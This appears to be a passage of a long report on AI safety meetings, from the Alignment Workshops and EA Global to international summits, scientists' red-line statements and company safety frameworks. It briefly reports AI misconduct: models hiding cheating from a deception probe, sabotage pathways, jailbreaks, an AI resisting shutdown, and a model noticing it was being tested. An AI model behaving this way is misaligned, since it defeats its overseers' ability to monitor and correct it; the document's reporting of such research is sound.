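These workshops cost far more per person than a social event at somebody else's conference. Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for the one in New Orleans, or about $1,100 per participant, compared with about $15 for the Center for AI Safety's 2022 meetup. FAR.AI reached more people by adding informal events around the workshops. Over 500 guests attended an evening social in New Orleans (Tan, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, 2024). In Vienna, about 250 researchers came to an open social, and nearly 100 stayed for an informal day of talks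 and discussions (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024).

The workshops are hard to get into. Applicants fill in a form about their experience, what they hope to learn and whom they want to meet. The newcomer who went to London and wrote *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) came from a research fellowship that accepted fewer than 1% of its applicants. Even so, FAR.AI invited only about 15% of the fellows who applied.

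The newcomer was studying machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and wanted to tell whether the knowledge was gone or the model had only stopped showing it. An app listed everyone attending and let them book meetings, so the newcomer had three or four one-to-one conversations a day. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer and criticised the project as if reviewing a paper. Someone else suggested a collaboration over coffee. Gatherings are supposed to match collaborators this way, but this is a single account by someone who was pleased to have been chosen.

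The workshops also provide some of the sustained contact that Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs. Stephen Casper, who studies attacks on AI models, spoke at six workshops in a row, from Vienna to Seoul. Kimin Lee of the Korean university KAIST gave a short talk in Santa Cruz in 2024 and helped plan the Seoul programme.

### What people from rival companies told one another

The Seoul workshop was off the record by default. According to the event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), reporters could attend if they wore badges, but they couldn't report a conversation unless the other person clearly agreed. Speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record. FAR.AI posts recordings of the talks at its workshops, but outsiders have no way to judge the private discussions.

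The public half is already fairly candid. In San Diego, Sam Bowman of Anthropic went through a 60-page report that describes nine ways sabotage by the company's model Claude Opus 4 could lead to catastrophic harm. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) quotes Bowman's view that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. The next day Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that every leading model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Some companies had made jailbreaks harder to find, increasing the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours. The workshop ended with a panel of staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

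Noam Brown of OpenAI described a flaw in safety testing that affects all these companies. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79%, although the new model was much better in use. The older model had kept up by thinking for longer, and Brown saw the real gap only when he plotted each model's score against its thinking time. Testers can't let a model think until it stops improving, because the newest models are still improving after tens of millions of tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning. A company could therefore test a model with little thinking time, get a reassuring score and release a model that becomes dangerous once a customer pays for more thinking. Brown suggested testing with several amounts of thinking time and extrapolating from the results.

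This is useful to competitors, but Brown could have told them in a blog post or at ICML the same week. The argument that rivals need a separate meeting to speak frankly therefore depends mostly on the private conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

### Did anyone change their mind?

FAR.AI's accounts of the workshops include attendance figures and summaries of talks, but no survey of participants. Its events page quotes Brad Knox of the University of Texas, who called the workshop the most productive academic event per unit of time he had attended, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who said it was becoming her "go-to event in alignment". Neither is a neutral source, since Knox had helped plan the Vienna workshop and Dragan the one in Santa Cruz.

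FAR.AI's Vael Gates knew how to run a follow-up survey. In 2022 Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, and later asked 86 of them whether the conversation had made any difference. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 (95%) replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so an organiser who invited only people who expressed interest would have missed them.

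People may exaggerate such effects to please an interviewer, and Gates had no comparison group. Results from private conversations also may not apply to conferences. Still, the same questions would suit a workshop, and *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports that Gates later led the two workshops of 2024 with a colleague.

### CHAI, IASEAI and ILIAD

CHAI's workshop is the most like a retreat. For the tenth one, on 4–7 June 2026, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to Asilomar, where FLI had drafted its principles. The Chatham House Rule applied. CHAI also let anyone submit a poster that year and guaranteed a place to presenters whose posters were accepted, so students without connections could attend. But posters and private discussions leave less of a record than papers do, so it is difficult to trace any particular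 piece of research to ten years of CHAI workshops.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is more like a learned society. Its membership is open, and researchers submit papers for review to its conference, which first met in Paris in February 2025. This makes its output easier to examine. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and a regular speaker at the Alignment Workshops, gives an example in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*. A paper for the 2026 conference is about a safety valve that would automatically shut down an AI system once it became dangerously capable, but such a system might also be capable enough to resist.

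The other paper, for the 2027 conference, proves that an AI assistant cannot meet all of these conditions:

- It gives people with good intentions as much help as possible.
- It gives people with bad intentions less help than it could.
- Its advice doesn't depend on who is asking.

Some results about AI assistants don't need an experiment, but reviewers at a machine learning conference might have asked for one anyway. For example, suppose one person wants to make a coworker miserable, and another fears that a coworker plans to do this to them. The most helpful answer to the second person is a list of tactics to watch for. The first person wants the same list and can get it by pretending to be the second. The assistant's designer must therefore make it less helpful to honest people, accept that it will fully help some dishonest ones, or let it judge whom it is talking to.

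Theorists have gone further and set up meetings for their own research. ILIAD, which first met in Berkeley in 2024, is a conference on the mathematics of alignment, in the tradition of MIRI's workshops. People apply to attend, and the organisers have started a reviewed proceedings. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* describes an even more speculative series, which held its third meeting in Berkeley in May 2026, also by application. The meetings cover what a stable society would look like after AGI, and whether human values that confer no competitive advantage could survive in it.

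Such questions would be hard to discuss in a ten-minute slot at ICML. But theorists who mostly meet one another may lose touch with the people who build AI systems. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind complained at the London workshop that many theoretical proposals ignore how companies train and deploy models. He thinks theory helps most when it makes testable predictions and accounts for what a method would cost to run.

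Not every new meeting is selective. AI Safety Tracker lists a free one-day conference in Oxford, also in its third year in 2026, that is open to people with no research experience.

### Reviewers, sceptics and engineers

AI safety researchers seem to have kept submitting their work to outside reviewers after the field started its own meetings. FAR.AI's Obfuscation Atlas is a good example. Chris Cundy and colleagues trained models with a penalty for deception, which they detected using a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. A heavier penalty mostly taught the models to hide their cheating, either by justifying it or by changing the activity that the probe reads, although at some settings the models did work honestly. The field's own meetings gave these results an early audience when one of the researchers presented them in London in March 2026. In July ICML, which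 had also reviewed the paper, gave it an honourable mention among its outstanding papers, and Cundy spoke about it at the Seoul workshop, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

Sceptics who think the whole subject is a distraction are harder to keep at the field's own conferences, because they are unlikely to fill in a form about their interest in alignment. FAR.AI does invite critics of the field's methods. Christopher Summerfield of Oxford argued that research on scheming AI may be circular, and compared it with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. In Vienna, Nicholas Carlini warned alignment researchers not to repeat the history of adversarial examples, where thousands of papers had achieved little.

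Another invitation-only meeting shows how much the views of people selected this way can differ from those of other AI researchers. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the Summit on Existential Security for leaders in the field in February 2026, and the organisers surveyed attendees beforehand. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and expected an even chance of AGI by 2033. One reader pointed out that published AI researchers had given much later dates in a 2023 survey, with the middle half of answers running from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That survey used a stricter definition, full automation of all jobs instead of more than 90% of them, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

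Another reader described an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people partly for their views, give them memos by the group's central figures, poll them and then report that leaders agree. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any memos. This answers the concern about the memos better than the concern about who was invited. The survey also took place only before the summit, so it can't show whether the discussions changed anyone's mind.

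Engineers were working on safety long before AI companies were, and they have mostly met elsewhere. On 26 February 2025, about 80 people gathered at the University of Pennsylvania for a workshop based on a National Science Foundation (NSF) grants programme. According to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the grant-holders came from control theory, formal methods (the mathematical side of verification), or work on systems that combine software and machinery, as robots do. The organiser, Rajeev Alur, also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models for other perspectives.

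The participants divided into four groups, on defining safety, designing for it, analysing it, and attacks and defences. The first group found that people used "safety" in several senses. For a drone, it might mean never hitting the ceiling, withstanding an attacker, or explaining itself to the people around it. The participants agreed that context also matters, since a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

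Speakers at the Alignment Workshops have been asking for much of what these engineers do. Russell argued in Vienna that AI needs the rigour of aviation and nuclear engineering, and Gleave called in Seoul for a technical standard that would give people more than 99% confidence that a system is safe. The engineers don't have such a standard ready for large AI models. They acknowledge in their report that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that nobody can state mathematically. But they know a great deal about which guarantees are possible, and the two groups hardly meet. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah is the only person listed for the Pennsylvania workshop who is also named as a speaker in the published accounts of the Alignment Workshops. The groups are linked more by funding than by people, since Open Philanthropy helped to fund both the NSF programme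 and the workshop in New Orleans.

The separation is also bad for the engineers. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is on the Pennsylvania list, although the participants discussed attacks on language models and how to defend against them. Nobody from the leading companies was there to dispute the participants' conclusions, which may be right: the AI industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from it, and governments should therefore fund academics to study it.

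## What does EA Global do for AI safety?

Most guests at an Alignment Workshop are already researchers. EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference series, also draws people who are still deciding what to work on, and it introduces them to people who might advise, hire or fund them. Many attendees work on poverty or farm animals rather than AI.

EA Global grew out of the Effective Altruism Summit, which first met in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013. It began in 2015 with three conferences in one month, in California, Oxford and Melbourne. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the series, had held 24 conferences by August 2025, according to its *10 Years of EA Global* (2025). The early ones were cheap, and one Melbourne attendee remembers the catering as carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus. Amy Labenz, who had produced the last three Singularity Summits, joined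 in 2016 and still directs CEA's events.

### The panel at Google and AI's share of the programme

The California conference took place at Google's headquarters. Conn reports that Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares shared a panel there, and that FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna and Anthony Aguirre gave talks. Jaan Tallinn spoke at the Oxford event.

All four panellists had taken part in the Puerto Rico conference seven months earlier, where FLI needed AI professors to take the risk seriously. The audience at Google had already accepted that they should give their money and time to whatever does the most good, so anyone the panel convinced had a reason to act. They also had projects to support, because FLI had named the winners of its grants about a month before. But nobody seems to have surveyed the audience before and after the panel, so we can only guess at its effect.

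CEA's headline figures count people from all causes together, so the programme is a better guide to AI's share. The programme focused most on AI in February 2024, when CEA limited its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. Speakers discussed both engineered pandemics and "scheming" AI systems, which hide their real aims from their developers, but some attendees still complained that there was too much AI. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024) reports that 37% of respondents to the feedback survey rated the event more valuable than a standard EA Global, 9% rated it less valuable, and 20% had never been to a standard one.

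CEA dropped the restriction the following year anyway. It said that most attendees would have come to an ordinary EA Global, and it wanted to promote effective altruism's general principles instead of one cause. Zach Robinson, CEA's new chief executive, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) that "EA is not AI safety". He had also opened that year's London conference. *Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London* (2024), an attendee's account, says many people noticed an apparent conflict between the principles-first approach and CEA's expectation that AI would remain its top priority.

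The two positions are compatible, since a movement can think AI matters most today and still want members who would notice if that changed. But holding both means that AI safety gets many of its recruits through an organisation with a broader purpose. In June 2025 the London programme included a panel on insect farming, and more than 400 people filled the closing session on how effective altruism relates to AI safety. By August CEA also employed someone to lead a separate programme of AI events.

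### Half an hour with a stranger

Meetings are the main activity at EA Global, and attendees book them in advance instead of fitting them between talks, as people do at most conferences. For example, a statistics student wondering whether to work on AI safety can use an app called Swapcard before the conference to find people in the field and ask some of them for half an hour. That leaves time for more than the one question the student might get to ask after a talk. One person might explain what a research team looks for in applicants, and another might say that the student's proposed project has already been tried twice and failed.

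Attendees at the February 2024 conference booked an average of 6.7 meetings each through the app, up from 5.2 at the previous year's events. That November, CEA tested how much the talks mattered by removing a stage from its Boston conference. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities* reports that CEA spent about $55,000 less on sound and video than the year before, and that only a couple of people complained in the feedback survey that there was too little on the programme.

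CEA mainly measures EA Global by the number of new "connections" attendees make, meaning people they would now feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as comments on a draft. It counts a connection as "impactful" if it might speed up the attendee's path to doing good, for example by leading to a job.

| Event | Attendance | Cost per person | New connections per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global, all of 2023 | No figure | $1,900 | 9.7 |
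| EA Global Bay Area, February 2024 | 820 | $1,900 | 9.1 |
| EA Global, all of 2024 | 2,870 | $1,300 | 9.4 |
| EA Global London, June 2025 | 1,596 | $850 | No figure |
| EAGxAmsterdam, December 2025 | 517 | €387 | 10 |

The yearly costs and the London figure are net of what attendees paid. The London figure comes from *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), which also estimates that people held more than 10,000 meetings that weekend. The London conference cost less per attendee than Open Philanthropy gave per attendee for the New Orleans Alignment Workshop.

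The last row is an "EAGx" event, which local organisers run with CEA's support. Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports about as many connections per person as EA Global, for much less money. Online conferences are cheaper still and produce around half as many connections per person. In the comments on CEA's *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023), a member of the events team acknowledged that CEA might run only online events if connections per dollar were all that mattered. They thought this would be a mistake, because people seem much less likely to make a big career change after an online event.

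That may well be right, but it shows that CEA doesn't fully trust its own measure, which counts ten connections with fellow students the same as ten with people who run research teams. One reader of the 2023 post argued that $2,000, then roughly the cost of one place at EA Global, could instead hire a London pub for an evening for 100 people, each of whom would surely get more than 1% of the benefit of a place at the conference. CEA replied that experts will travel to address hundreds of people but not a roomful, and that someone looking for a job needs a wide range of people to talk to.

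### From a connection to a career

Three or four months after each conference, CEA asks attendees what resulted from it. Many of the answers it published for 2024 concern AI. A law professor met a state legislator, and the two began working on a bill about liability for harm caused by AI. Another attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied and became a fellow. A third talked to people at several safety organisations, applied for jobs and eventually got an offer to be chief operating officer of a small one.

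CEA sometimes estimates an event's counterfactual effect by asking how likely a result would have been without it. Someone who became co-director of a national effective altruism group put the chance that they would have applied anyway at 50%. An animal welfare worker met a donor in London who gave their organisation about $35,000, and put the chance of meeting the donor otherwise at 5%. By that estimate, the conference accounts for 95% of the gift, or about $33,000.

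The same method can give a cost for each extra career change:

cost per extra career change = C / (N × k × p × (1 − q))

C is the cost of the conference, N the number of attendees and k the number of impactful connections each makes. Such a connection leads to a career change with probability p, and the person would have made that change anyway with probability q.

For February 2024, C was roughly $1.5 million, N was 820 and k was 4.15, which gives about 3,400 impactful connections at $440 each. Nobody has measured p, but if one connection in 100 leads someone to move into AI safety, that makes 34 career changes. If q is 50%, the conference caused 17 of them, at about $88,000 each. That would be a bargain if those people stayed in the field for years, since the Center for AI Safety assumed $500,000 in its model for one year of a research scientist's work.

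The result depends heavily on guesses, though. Only 184 people, or 22%, answered the survey used to estimate k, and people who enjoyed the conference were probably more likely to respond. If everyone else made half as many impactful connections, the average falls to about 2.5. People who have just had an exciting conversation about changing career may also underestimate how likely they were to do it anyway. If q is also 80%, the conference caused about four career changes, at roughly $360,000 each. If only one connection in 1,000 leads to a career change, all these costs are ten times higher.

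CEA's follow-up surveys can't settle p, because only 5–10% of attendees reply. They also come too early to catch slow effects. Angelina Li volunteered at EA Global in Boston in 2017, and Labenz wrote down her name as someone who had done well. Five years later Labenz invited her to join the events team, and Li doubts this would have happened otherwise. A survey in early 2018 would have missed it. (It is a slightly circular success for a conference to recruit its own staff, but a safety laboratory could find people in the same way.)

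More recently, CEA used public LinkedIn profiles to count people who had taken part in its programmes in the previous three years and now held a "high-impact" job. The total rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025 (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026). This method avoids low response rates, but the count covers all causes and programmes. *CEA is growing again*, which reports the figures, explicitly doesn't claim that CEA caused all these career changes.

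### What people credit for their careers

Organisations outside CEA have also asked people what influenced them. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes Open Philanthropy's survey of people doing, or interested in, longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future and includes much of AI safety. About a tenth as many people took it as took that year's general survey of effective altruists, so around 200. Rose asked them many more questions, including about their life stories, and chose people who had probably been influenced fairly recently, because the aim was to learn which programmes were working at the time.

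That is sensible for a funder, but it means the respondents were people for whom something had worked. Someone who went to EA Global, found it off-putting and chose another career would not have been on the list. The survey also measured influence through several different questions about what had mattered on people's journeys, so there is no single correct ranking.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, published a clearer ranking from its 2022 survey of users. 61% said 80,000 Hours itself had influenced their careers most, and 7% said CEA had. The charity's lead is unsurprising because the respondents were its own users. But 59% said CEA had also influenced their plans. When asked which of CEA's programmes had influenced them, 64% chose its online forum and 44% chose EA Global. Since 64% is more than the 59% who credited CEA, the question about programmes probably went only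 to that 59%, which would mean that about a quarter of all respondents credited EA Global.

EA Global therefore seems to influence many people's careers, but seldom to be the main influence. Suppose a physicist hears a podcast about AI risk, reads about it on the forum for a year, and then meets a future employer at EA Global. Without any one of these, the physicist might have stayed in physics. The people who run the podcast, the forum and the conference can each truthfully report a career change, so a funder who adds up their reports will count three career changes instead of one.

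Rethink Priorities' general survey, *EA Survey 2020*, found that people more engaged with the movement were more likely to name EA Global as a good influence. The conference may have made them more engaged, but CEA also chooses attendees partly for their engagement.

### Who gets in

Anyone can apply to EA Global, but CEA decides who may come. This led to a public argument in 2022, when critics wanted the conference to admit everyone willing to pay. They argued that its small size was a choice, since about 1,500 people had attended the latest one, while NeurIPS had 13,000.

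Rejection can be painful for people who have built their plans around being useful to the movement. *My personal story of rejection from EA Global* describes three unsuccessful applications in one year, the last with a recommendation from a well-connected friend. CEA declined to give feedback, and others in the movement who heard about the rejections shared many similar stories. Critics also worried that admission had become a sign of who belonged. None of this shows how many capable people gave up on AI safety after a rejection, and those who left quietly are unlikely to have written about it.

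The organisers' case rests on the one-to-one meetings. The head of a safety team has perhaps a dozen free slots in a weekend. They can read the profiles of 200 newcomers who ask for one and choose well, but if 1,000 ask, many with only a passing interest, choosing takes hours and the matches get worse. After a year or two the team head might stop coming, which would hurt the newcomers too. CEA also said that EA Global exists to improve the world, not to reward members of the movement. *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* calls people who work ordinary jobs and donate the historical "lifeblood of EA", but explains that EA Global is mostly for people facing other kinds of decision.

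This is a good argument for some filter, because half-hour meeting slots are scarce in a way that seats at a talk aren't, but it is a weaker argument for restricting admission. CEA could admit more people and limit how many meetings a newcomer may request, or let senior people hide their profiles. It could also test its admissions decisions with data it already has. If it looked up rejected applicants on LinkedIn, as it does its alumni, it could compare those it narrowly rejected with those it narrowly accepted, and learn what the conference does for borderline applicants and how much talent it turns away.

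At the end of 2024, CEA announced that it had adjusted its admissions bar to admit people with skills the movement lacked, even if they had not yet engaged deeply with it. This should help AI safety in particular, which needs experienced security engineers and civil servants who may never have read about effective altruism. Li and colleagues say CEA did not change the bar in 2025, when the number of unique attendees at EA Global grew by 28% to 2,943. They attribute the growth largely to sending more emails and moving the East Coast conference to New York. CEA also increased the number of its smaller, cheaper EA Summits from three to nine.

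By 2026 the organisers seemed more worried about people who never applied. Solar (2026), in *David Solar's quick takes*, wrote that the bar was "more accessible than people often assume" and expected May's London conference to be the biggest yet. A group from MIT FutureTech (2026), which studies the economics of AI, attended and met staff from the UK's AI safety institute and the funder Longview Philanthropy.

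### After FTX

Money had little to do with the 2022 rejections, since CEA was then admitting everyone it judged good enough. The San Francisco conference that July cost $3.6 million, more than any other EA Global. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) soon warned that it would have to spend less, because of FTX and because a stock market fall had left Open Philanthropy with less to give. It expected to restrict travel grants, serve fewer meals and perhaps turn away people who met its admission standard. The savings took time because CEA had already booked most of its 2023 venues, and three meals and some snacks at that year's Boston conference were still going to cost $550,000. By 2024 every EA Global cost less than $1.5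 million. Attendees paid 16% of the costs, up from under 5% the year before, and were slightly more likely to recommend the event than in 2023, which suggests that much of the earlier spending had achieved little.

The damage to the movement's reputation is harder to measure. Engagement with most of CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Robinson and CEA's chief of staff recall a fear of "downward spirals" that might have ended the movement, and mention a job candidate who had been reluctant to put anything connected with effective altruism on a CV. A survey of the public in early 2025 found that people who knew of the movement mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year earlier. But AI safety depends more on what machine learning researchers and government officials think, and some of them may avoid a conference with "EA" in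 its name however good the meetings are.

A reader of CEA's review of the February 2024 conference suggested running an AI safety event under another name, which might attract far more people. CEA replied that it had looked into this "quite a bit" but was unsure whether it was the right organisation to run such an event.

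## What have international summits and scientists' dialogues agreed since 2023?

In November 2023, Britain invited governments to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and three more summits have followed. EA Global can influence AI companies only through the people who attend it, but governments can also pass laws and pay for permanent institutions. Over the same years, small groups of Chinese and Western scientists have held their own meetings and written much bolder statements than the governments have.

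### The government summits

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They agreed to it on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), so diplomats must have settled most of the wording in advance. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories accepted that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, a far stronger warning than FLI's open letter of 2015. But the governments promised very little beyond further talks. They resolved to understand the risks and "as appropriate act".

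Two results outlasted the summit, and a British minister described both to the UK Parliament. One was a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, which became a series. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto a finding.

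The other was the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Britain had set up a taskforce for this work earlier in 2023, so the institute might well have existed without the summit. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have since founded their own. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a *Politico* report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024.

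At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model that helps someone acquire biological weapons or evades human oversight. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, notes that the ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit and that China did not sign. In 2026, researchers still listed agreed thresholds among the things the world needed. The summit's more important result was a set of promises from companies.

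France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China again both signed the summit's declaration. Eighty-six countries and two organisations initially endorsed it, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), the declaration has seven pillars. One covers both trustworthiness and energy efficiency, and the others cover matters such as skills, access and economic growth.

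| Summit | Signatories of the main declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, by the latest count | Signed | Signed |

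One reason for the shift away from safety may be that most governments care more about catching up. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This makes sense for a country with no leading AI company, since it has little influence over how OpenAI trains a model but can do a lot to get computers into its own schools.

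The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), Switzerland expects to spend about six million francs and has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims. Safety has a larger place in the motto than it had at the New Delhi summit, though half the motto is about innovation.

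### Red lines from Beijing

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, scientists at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued a statement from Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, had convened the meeting. There have been five dialogues so far.

The second, in Beijing in March 2024, shows how the scientists work. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes a first day of discussion that ended in a written statement, and a second day on which the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. About two dozen people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The policy archive AGORA's *Consensus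 Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the full text, with five red lines:

- AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help.
- None should act to increase its own power "unduly".
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
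- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

To enforce the red lines, the signatories proposed that governments register the largest models and training runs, and that developers demonstrate that their systems would not cross them. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The signatories also wanted AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

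Apart from the word "unduly", this is much easier to check than most of the 2017 Asilomar principles. Developers seem to have reached some of the lines already. Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the checking. They had already met in Venice in September 2024 to discuss how to enforce the Beijing list.

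The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was mainly about how people might misuse AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today.

It is harder to tell whether these meetings influenced Chinese policy. The organisers say officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but this is weak evidence because officials are usually polite to Turing Award winners. In 2026 President Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference. Stanford's DigiChina, in *Forum*, calls this his first known reference to the risk, but doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers do. China's leaders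 also had their own advisers. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and spoke publicly that summer about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

### The Singapore list

Singapore's government organised a larger meeting on 26 April 2025, for more than 100 people from 11 countries. Participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They set out to agree on research priorities and left out policy, which must have made agreement easier.

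A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Max Tegmark, took proposals from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, and circulated a draft. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text several times to keep the points of broad agreement. Unlike the Asilomar organisers, the drafters do not report a vote, so outsiders can't tell how strongly anyone supported a particular item.

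The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), groups its research priorities into three areas. Risk assessment covers tests of what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it that way and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening if it goes wrong. These areas cover nearly all technical safety research, so they would be little help to a funder choosing between projects.

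The more useful idea was to look for "areas of mutual interest", research that rivals can share with little harm to themselves. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Similarly, an American and a Chinese company could keep their training methods secret and still agree on how to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon.

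A second meeting in May 2026 drew people from 13 countries, and the contributors now included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more selective than the first consensus and identifies three urgent subjects: the growing misuse of AI, models that anyone can download and modify, and models that undermine oversight. In one example of the last, Apollo Research tested a version of Anthropic's Claude that remarked so often on being tested that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. The contributors also added a fourth part, on preparing society for failures, because prevention had not been enough.

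They conceded that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, the companies needed stronger reasons to use these methods rather than better research. Governments had tried to give them such reasons in Seoul.

### What became of the Seoul promise

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each framework would explain how the company tests for severe risks, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below that level. Four more companies had joined by February 2025.

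*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks of this kind, and that the commitments drew on them. The summit spread the practice to other companies and set a deadline.

Many companies weren't ready by the deadline of 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, named Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that had not met every part of the promise. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites what seems to be the same group's tracker. It reports that six of the original sixteen companies had fully kept the promise, four had partly kept it and six had fallen short.

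By March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all released theirs in the days around the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline made a difference. Progress stopped after the deadline, and in November *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the twenty companies as not having kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. Zhipu had no framework even though its chief executive had also signed the Beijing red lines.

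All three Chinese signatories are among the six. However, in December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers made domestic commitments, including to test for severe threats, that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul ones.

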